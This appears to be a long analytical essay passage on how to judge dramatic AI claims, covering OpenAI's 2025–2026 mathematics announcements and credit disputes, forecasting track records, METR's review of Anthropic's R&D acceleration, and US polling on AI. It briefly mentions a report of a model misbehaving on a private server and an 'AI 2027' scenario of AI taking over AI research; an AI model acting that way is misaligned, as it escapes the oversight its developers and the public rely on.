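"AI solves famous problem" sounds like one claim, but it usually combines five:

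1. The result is correct.
2. It is new.
3. The AI did most of the work, and people did little.
4. The announcement gives fair credit to earlier work.
5. The result shows something about the AI's ability in general.

An AI model can produce a new and correct result without improving on the best one already known. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, gives a small example. In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper about gradient descent, a standard method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeated steps downhill. That version proved that a certain smoothness property holds for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how quickly the function's slope can change. After 17 and a half minutes, the model had a new proof that worked up to 1.5/*L*, and Bubeck confirmed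 that it was correct. This improved on the first version, but a later version of the paper had already reached 1.75/*L*, the best possible value.

The physicist Alex Lupsasca's experiment, in the same paper, shows how much a person can contribute without writing any of the answer. Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes it wrongly answered that there were none beyond the trivial ones. Lupsasca started again with an easier version of the equation, for empty space, and the model solved both that version and then the original. The headline "AI derives black hole symmetries" would be true, but it would leave out that Lupsasca already knew the answer and had chosen a warm-up problem that led towards it.

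### October 2025: ten "unsolved" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues on a website. On October 12, 2025, Bubeck posted that GPT-5 had "solved" one of them by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). The post was accurate, and the quotation marks around "solved" were a joke. Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had found ten such problems that were "listed as open". Finally, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

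The claim had lost its most important detail, the literature search, as Allport and Postman described. But the people passing it on were colleagues at one company with access to the facts, not strangers.

Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that contained one. (The Decoder printed the phrase as "a dramatic misinterpretation", which shifts the blame to readers.) Marcus reports in *Erdosgate* that experts objected within hours. He adds that about 100,000 people had viewed Bubeck's own post before Bubeck deleted it the next day, saying that people had misunderstood it.

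The sceptics were right about the posts, but some drew a broader conclusion that did not last. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI's most immediate use in mathematics was speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, not solving the hardest open problems.

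In November, less than five weeks after the posts, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) reported four new mathematical results in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They had checked the results themselves and called them "modest in scope". They put their literature searches on Erdős problems in one chapter and their new results on them in another. Sellke, Bubeck and Weil, who had produced a careless claim in October, were all co-authors on this more careful paper, and their company's commercial interests had not changed.

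### May 2026: the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An ordinary square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and a cleverly rescaled grid gives

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

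On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, it had found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof gave no value for δ. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that it could be 0.014, and followed up within the month with *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The gain is tiny at any practical scale, since *n*^0.014 reaches 10 only when *n* is about 10^71. It matters because mathematicians had believed for almost 80 years that no such gain was possible.

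Readers had good reason to believe the proof was correct as soon as it was announced, because outside mathematicians had already checked it. Nine of them published a shorter version that people could follow in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the result a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

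OpenAI chose whom to show the result to and which comments to display, which is a reason to discount the praise a little. Bloom's participation is harder to discount, because he had publicly contradicted an OpenAI vice-president seven months earlier and was evidently willing to do it again. This time, when asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, he answered with "a moderated yes".

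OpenAI also wrote that the model had solved the problem "autonomously". According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, the technical paper lists OpenAI as its only author, but Lijie Chen ran the model, and Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Staff also chose the collection of Erdős problems on which they tested it. The proof is still the model's work, but "autonomously" might lead a reader to think that the model chose its own problem and confirmed that its proof was correct. OpenAI reported how often its models could solve this problem with different amounts of computing, but not how many of the other problems they failed to solve.

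The broadest claim was that the abilities behind the proof would be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. In its favour, OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. However, the Leiden Declaration points out that computers can check formal proofs automatically, which gives companies almost unlimited feedback for training. A biologist who proposes a drug, by contrast, has to wait for trials. Success in mathematics is therefore real evidence of reasoning ability, but it probably overstates how well the same model would do in fields where nobody can check its answers quickly.

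### August 2026: ten results and a missing decade

On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results found by an internal version of its Astra model. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists them. They include tighter limits on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, and solutions to three Erdős problems.

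This time OpenAI published its evidence with the announcement, so the declaration's complaint about announcements without papers, made two months earlier, did not apply. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), OpenAI released a 249-page collection of manuscripts and a proof of each result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but the published files contained no "sorry". People still have to confirm that the theorem in each file matches the one announced, but they don't have to trust OpenAI that the proof is valid.

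The trouble was in one sentence of the announcement. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company described problems that had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, experts had found recent work by other people inside two of the most exciting proofs, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported:

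- **Sphere packing.** The proof hinged on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. The paper presented it as its own. Miller called this plagiarism in effect, and said it pointed to research misconduct.
- **Non-sofic groups.** Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler, finite structures can approximate every group (a set of objects that combine according to certain rules). Astra's proof that some groups resist this combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019.

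OpenAI's sentence is partly defensible because it includes the words "on the main result," and nobody had settled the second question before Astra did. But most readers would take the sentence to mean that people had been stuck for ten years, and the two papers show that they hadn't. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper, and blamed a "big PR machine" for the announcement. OpenAI changed the wording within a week and promised small updates to the paper. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that by September 8 OpenAI was saying Astra had resolved or made "substantial progress" on such problems.

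The theorems were new, and the failure to give proper credit for earlier work did not undermine the mathematics. Some critics argued that the result was not really new because the proof uses earlier ideas, and Gebru and Bender's column leans that way. But human mathematicians also build proofs by combining other people's ideas. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper and so had the most reason to feel slighted, called the result on groups "creative and at the same time elementary".

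mjtsai (2026), in *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*, quotes a narrower observation that Gowers made in mid-August. The most notable results from language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples, where the model needs to find one object with the right properties. The August set already contained exceptions. One of the ten determines the largest possible volume of a certain kind of shape in every dimension, which no single example could do. Tao's outlook had also changed. Math Scholar quotes a New Scientist article in which Tao says that mathematics needs a huge overhaul of its culture and practices by the end of the year.

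#### How many problems did the model fail to solve?

Willison (2026) asked a better question on the day of the announcement. OpenAI had put the cost of the computing at about $2,000, and Willison noted that there was no news of how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. (Even the figure was unclear. Willison understood it as the cost of each result, and Scientific American as the cost of all ten.)

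*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided such selection by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom picked 68 problems from the 652 open ones on his website, all still open in August 2026, and each AI model had to prove or disprove them in Lean without help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). With a budget of $300 per problem, the attempt could have cost up to $20,400, or about $10,200 per problem solved.

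That score doesn't contradict the August announcement. Bloom chose problems that were hard as well as interesting, and the list left out every problem that AI had already solved. A model that solves even two of them is doing original research, and newer models have appeared since. But 3% is a much better guide to how the model does on a hard open problem than ten successes out of an unknown number of attempts.

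### September 2026: the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's September 8 announcement was the most dramatic of the four. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents produced a proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof, so it is correct.

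The next day, *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads* (akitaonrails, 2026) described the announcement as propaganda and the solution as brute force. But whether a proof works doesn't depend on how it was found, and using 10,000 agents doesn't make a problem easy when it had resisted mathematicians for generations. The post makes a stronger point about general ability. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience to "the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence), then added that "everyone has a different definition of AGI". Proving a theorem can't confirm that AGI has arrived when the term has no agreed meaning.

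The dispute over credit began two days before the announcement, when, according to InternetUA, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a statement suggesting that someone had improperly borrowed and credited work. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished research with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that research. It also says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

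Unlike the August complaints, this complaint is hard for outsiders to judge. Anyone can check the earlier ones by comparing the arguments with Miller's 2016 paper, but the evidence here consists of private conversations and OpenAI's own records. Both sides have something to gain, since Alpöge's employer is OpenAI's main rival. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can blow up without an outside force. Terence Tao (November 2026) described it in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...". The proof leaves little doubt that they had serious ideas about the problem, but it doesn't establish where OpenAI's ideas came from.

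### Which claims held

| Claim | Erdős posts, October 2025 | Unit distance, May 2026 | Ten results, August 2026 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is correct | Yes, but the solutions came from published papers (clear within hours) | Yes (checked before release) | Yes (computer-checked at release) | Yes (computer-checked at release) |
| It is new | No (clear within hours) | Yes (clear at release) | Yes, though two proofs relied on recent ideas by others (clear within a week) | The theorem is; the origin of the method is still in dispute |
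| People did little of the work | No, earlier authors had solved all ten (clear within hours) | Mostly; staff chose the problems and checked the proof (clear within days) | Partly; published research supplied key ideas (clear within a week) | Still in dispute |
| The credit is fair | No (corrected within about a day) | Yes, so far as anyone has shown | Not at first (OpenAI amended its wording within a week) | Still in dispute after three months |
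| It shows general ability | It showed skill at searching the literature | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The news view fits the first two rows better. After October 2025, every result was correct and every theorem was new, and within a year the achievements went from finding old papers to solving a problem with a million-dollar prize. Anyone who dismissed the whole series as marketing missed one of the fastest advances in the history of mathematics. The promotion view fits the next two rows better, because OpenAI twice had to withdraw or amend what its people had written.

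### What a company's motive can show

OpenAI stood to gain from all four announcements, so its motive can't explain why one claim collapsed within hours and the others held. A company will promote a false result as eagerly as a true one if its staff believe it, so its desire for attention is little evidence of whether the result is correct. A published proof is strong evidence that it is, because anyone can run the file, and a mistake would embarrass the company in front of the experts it hoped to impress.

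Motive is a better guide to how a claim is framed. The two clear errors in the series, "previously unsolved" and "no progress", both made the AI's work look more original than it was. That could be chance, since both errors would flatter OpenAI a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to flatter or undersell it. But the claims also grew bolder as they moved from the people who had done the work towards the public. In October the researcher's post was accurate and the vice-president's was false. In August, if Fournier-Facio is right, the mathematicians took more care over credit than the people who wrote the announcement.

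The same reasoning applies to the critics. Miller was defending his own research, and the declaration's signatories were defending their profession. Anyone can read the 2016 paper and confirm that the argument appears there, but these interests are some reason to be cautious about the word "misconduct", which implies intent.

The view that dramatic AI claims are mostly news is easiest to defend in mathematics, because a company that has a proof can publish it. There is no equivalent of a Lean proof for a resignation post or a report that a model misbehaved on a private server, so readers have to rely more on who is speaking. They can still judge the parts of a claim separately. A reader can accept that an intrusion happened, because the victim also reported it, but wait for better evidence before accepting the company's description of how clever its model was.

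## Whether insiders judge AI claims better than the public

When a claim comes without a proof that anyone can run, readers often rely on insiders' judgment. They have good reason to, since staff at AI companies see unreleased models and internal test results, and AI researchers elsewhere can usually tell a hard result from an easy one. But insiders also know one another, often have money at stake, and mostly entered the field because they already expected AI to matter. The newsletter Understanding AI described many of the people at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, as "AGI-pilled", or convinced that human-level AI is coming soon. Sceptics who think AI is practically useless were less well represented. If people at such an event agree about an incident, their agreement may reflect only the outlook that brought them there.

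Company staff and other AI researchers also have different evidence. A university researcher may know a lot about how models work but have no more access to an unreleased model than a journalist does.

### The forecasting record

Forecasts offer a partial test, because people make them before anyone knows the outcome. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

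| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 (Todd: 6 hours) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
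| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 (Todd: 7% chance by end of 2027) | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters but still underestimated progress on both tests. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he hadn't appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%. His only forecast that may prove too high is $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026.

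This review is useful, but it is a loose test because Todd chose the comparisons himself and did not apply one scoring rule to every group. The outcomes also aren't independent. Faster progress in general would raise all of them, so someone who predicted only that would look accurate on every row.

In a stricter test in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts in several fields about the risks facing humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the superforecasters underestimated it more. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal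 score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI did achieve that score. The experts had given this outcome 3.7 times the probability, but 8.6% was still a poor forecast.

The institute has since set up a panel that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. At its launch, experts expected much faster progress than the public did but differed little from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast was too slow, but much closer than the 2054 date researchers had given less than a year earlier. Part of the gap between the two forecasts may come from the wording, since helping to solve a problem is easier than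 solving it.

Wording can also mislead the people who run a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict which scenario for AI progress the panel's own members would later choose as the best match for reality, but it first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of each scenario. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected the report after readers objected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing among the standard weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees).

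#### Company leaders and a sceptic

Company leaders have a worse record in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions. By September 2026, only one of the five predictions it had settled had come true, the one about the gold medal. The misses included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

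The ledger is a short, hand-picked list of the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as slightly optimistic. Both assessments can be right, because company leaders' forecasts are much less reliable about whether something will happen this year than about whether it will happen soon. Leaders also have an advantage unrelated to judgement, because they decide how much to spend on making their forecasts come true.

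Dismissing insiders altogether has worked badly as well. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu examined the record of a widely cited critic of the AI industry. In November 2024, Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" that had turned to AI because it no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron is only one critic, chosen for his prominence, so his record can't represent that of all critics.

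#### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. The scenario was among the few forecasts that predicted faster progress than actually occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

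Their expectations then moved several times. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little change and somewhat more confidence (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

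The biggest reason was a report by METR, whose staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But METR also said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, in which case, by the same arithmetic, AI's contribution would be about 1.2.

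The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, in the same month that *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported on such changes of mind. If Sentinel was reacting to the same METR report, the two revisions count as one piece of evidence.

These revisions support the value of private evidence more than the value of expertise. Lifland and his coauthors had spent years on the question and built detailed models of it, but a few weeks of someone else's access to one company changed their forecast more than their own work had.

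### Judging a trend and judging an incident

None of this shows that insiders are good at judging a single incident in its first hours. Forecasters can take weeks over a question and extrapolate from past results, while a person looking at a startling post needs to know who produced it and what its words mean. In October 2025, Kevin Weil had far better access to GPT-5 than Thomas Bloom did, but Bloom knew what "open" meant on his own website, which was enough to settle the claim. Andrej Karpathy could not tell from his knowledge of language models who had written the Moltbook post he shared.

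Someone who misjudges the trend in AI can still judge a particular incident correctly. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics. Todd notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt turned out to be right. Three months later, Marcus was right that the claim about ten unsolved Erdős problems was false.

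People who believe every dramatic AI claim also score well on the recent record. Suppose one person gives every such claim a 90% chance of being true, while another investigates each claim and gives the true ones 80% and the false ones 30%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower is better. If all ten claims in a test are true, the believer scores 0.01 and the investigator 0.04. If four of the ten are false, the believer scores 0.33 and the investigator 0.06. In Todd's comparisons, nearly every surprise was that AI progressed faster than expected, so they can't distinguish a good judge from an enthusiast.

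No well-known study scores experts' immediate reactions to AI incidents against what later checks found. The nearest evidence comes from crowds on forecasting platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, including some forecasts made only hours ahead. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. But those forecasts pool many people's judgements on questions with clear answers, while an expert posting about a screenshot is one person judging a claim, often when nobody has defined what would make it true.

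A proper study would list the incidents in advance by a fixed rule, record what named experts posted in the first 48 hours, and score those posts once independent checks were complete. It would also have to account for experts who didn't post, since those who doubt their first impressions may stay silent.

First-hand experience is less reliable than it feels. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI and others without it. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial shows that skilled people can use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it helps, though models have improved so much since then that it doesn't show that AI slows programmers today. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the company's models provided little evidence about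 overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

### What happens when experts see each other's estimates

AI researchers usually read one another's posts about an incident, sometimes endorse them publicly, as Jacob Coxon's colleagues did, and may revise their own views in response. Two experiments produced apparently opposite results on whether this exchange of views makes a group more accurate.

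Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and paid them for accurate answers to factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a year. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of the group's answers, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw neither. Students who saw the others' answers gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become more accurate.

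A simple identity explains how this can happen:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true number is 120 and three experts guess 60, 100 and 140. Their average is 100, which is 20 too low. If each then moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 80, 100 and 120. The individual guesses are closer to the truth on average, but the group's average is still 100. If they move halfway again, to 90, 100 and 110, the true number is outside their range. An outsider who saw only these last guesses would think the experts had nearly settled the question.

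In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola recruited 1,360 people online, mostly to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the calories in a meal, and put them in groups of 40. In the decentralised groups, each person was connected to four others and saw their average answer. The average estimate in these groups became more accurate over two rounds of revision, because people whose first answers were better tended to change them less. Suppose three people's guesses average 100 and the true number is 120. If the person who guessed 60 moves to 80 and the other two keep their answers, the average rises to about 107.

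In other groups, everyone was connected to one central person. Their average moved towards that person's estimate, and became more accurate only if the truth lay in that direction.

The shape of the network can't fully explain the different results, since nobody was at the centre of Lorenz's groups either. Both results depend on whether the best-informed people stick to their answers. In Becker's decentralised groups, they did so enough to pull the average towards the truth. Lorenz also had far fewer participants, so a modest improvement would have been harder to detect.

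AI researchers on X look most like Becker's centralised groups, because a few accounts have enormous audiences. Many researchers see these accounts' first verdicts before forming their own, which makes X worse than either experiment, where everyone wrote down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. But a reply that gives reasons can still move the whole group in the right direction, as Bloom's did, even if its author has few followers.

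### Where researchers and the public disagree

The groups can also be compared on a question whose answers nobody can yet check. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about whether AI systems could have experiences, such as perceiving things or feeling pleasure and pain.

AI researchers and the public gave similar forecasts of when AI systems would have experiences. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had them, compared with 5% for the public. For 2034 the figures were 25% and 30%, and for 2100 they were 70% and 60%. The two groups' overall forecasts did not differ significantly, and both groups were only about 50% confident in them. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI systems would never have experiences, compared with 25% for the public.

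The two groups differed more about what would count as evidence. Most of the public thought that an AI would need experiences to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most researchers did not think so for any of the abilities in the survey. A moving story by an AI could therefore persuade many readers, but not most researchers, that the AI feels something. Researchers' knowledge of how models learn probably does help here. But they can't use it to determine whether any system has experiences, and Blake Lemoine's case shows that some insiders draw the same conclusion as the public.

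The public and researchers also differed about policy. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of researchers. The public was also more likely to agree that developers should never choose to build them (41%, compared with 17% of researchers). These are partly differences in values, which expertise cannot settle. They may also reflect interests, since such rules would restrict researchers' work.

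### Evidence that insiders cannot publish

The strongest reason to trust insiders is that they have private evidence, but the public can't examine it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. That is plausible, and if it is true, withholding the evidence would benefit safety, but it would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

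The remaining evidence is mostly a measurement of how fast Anthropic's models improve on a combined scale of many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The published numbers alone would justify much less certainty than some reactions to them showed. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it was not decisive either.

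Readers must therefore decide how far to trust METR, because trust in an evaluator can affect their conclusion as much as additional evidence can. Suppose that a careful evaluator would report a large speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a reader who thought the speed-up was 20% likely to be real should now think it 50% likely. If the reader also thinks there is a 30% chance that the evaluator would have reported a speed-up regardless, the ratio falls to 0.86/0.44, or just under 2, and the reader's estimate should rise only to about 33%.

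There are some reasons to trust METR's report. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. Its staff also don't seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their surprise makes it less likely that they would have reported one regardless of the evidence.

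Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that other people were surprised. Insiders had been saying for months that their private evidence was alarming, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. He thought people who changed their minds because of METR should have listened sooner. His criticism is partly fair, since the estimate was public. But outsiders had reason to discount warnings from people who might have sounded alarmed whatever they saw, and METR's access was valuable because it let someone else check their claims.

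The same investigation showed that a company's public statements can understate a capability. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

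The view that companies always exaggerate doesn't predict that one would report a low figure, but a low figure can be convenient too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would let more people examine it. The public would still have to rely on other people's accounts of what it contains, but at least some of those people would answer to voters rather than to the company.

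## Whether viral incidents change public opinion for long

In the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, pollsters found that most Americans were worried about AI, and some headlines presented this as a reaction to the news. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) relied on a single Politico poll. The word "now" implies that fewer people were terrified before, but one poll can't show a change, and many of the people who were worried may have felt the same in August.

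### How to measure an incident's effect

To measure how an incident changed opinion, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after it. Asking again some weeks later shows whether the change lasted.

An incident may not have caused the change in opinion that follows it, because opinion can already be moving. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, or about two points a month. At that rate, two polls taken a month apart would have shown a rise of about two points even if an incident between them had no effect.

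A comparison group helps to remove that trend:

effect = change among people who saw the incident − change among people who did not

Suppose concern rises from 50% to 58% among people who saw a post, and from 40% to 45% among people who didn't. The post's estimated effect is the difference between those increases, or three points. Even that could be too high, because people who see posts about AI may follow other AI news.

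Random assignment solves this problem. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly choose when its television advertisements started in different parts of the state. The researchers polled voters daily and found that the advertisements had a strong effect on support for Perry, but most of it was gone about a week later. Researchers can't schedule a viral incident at random, but if a survey is under way when one breaks, they can compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after.

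If the effects of AI incidents fade as quickly as the effects of those advertisements, poll results will depend heavily on when the poll is taken. If an incident raised concern by six points and half of the effect disappeared each week, only about 0.4 points would remain after four weeks. An incident that looked important in a poll during the first week would be missed by a poll a month later.

Small effects are also hard to detect. If two polls each have a margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin on the difference between them is about five points (the square root of 3.5² + 3.5²). Reducing that to two points would take about 4,800 people in each poll, and most polls on AI include between 1,000 and 1,500. Suppose 10% of American adults read an essay and a fifth of those change their answer. That is more than five million people, but the national figure would move by only two points, which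 an ordinary pair of polls would probably not detect.

### Polls that repeated a question

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare, and that most surveys cover only a single point in time. One of the few useful series comes from YouGov, which asks people how concerned they are that AI could cause "the end of the human race on Earth".

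| Date of YouGov poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% |

The last figure is eight points higher than in March 2025 but the same as in April 2023, three years earlier, so the apparent change depends on which poll it is compared with. The 2023 poll came days after an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The later fall to 37% could therefore be the reaction to the letter wearing off, but without a poll from before the letter, nobody can tell.

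Two viral incidents took place between the last two polls in the table. Moltbook opened in January 2026 and Matt Shumer's essay spread in February. Concern about the end of the human race went from 43% to 45%, well within the margin of error. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society was 47% in June 2025 and, according to YouGov (2026), 46% in April 2026. Tens of millions of views had no visible effect on either figure.

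An Economist/YouGov poll taken February 13–16, while Shumer's essay was circulating, also suggests that opinion changed little. In the poll, 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 45% expected a mostly negative effect on the economy. YouGov (2026) reports no significant change in either result since September 2025. Most people already expected job losses, so the essay's warning about office work matched what they believed. The essay could still have made them expect the losses sooner, which the poll didn't measure.

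#### The same people, asked twice

Most polls interview new people each time, so part of any change comes from who happened to answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania mostly avoided this problem by interviewing 1,241 people twice in 2026, first between February 17 and March 20 and again between June 16 and July 19. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives results for these people and for the full samples.

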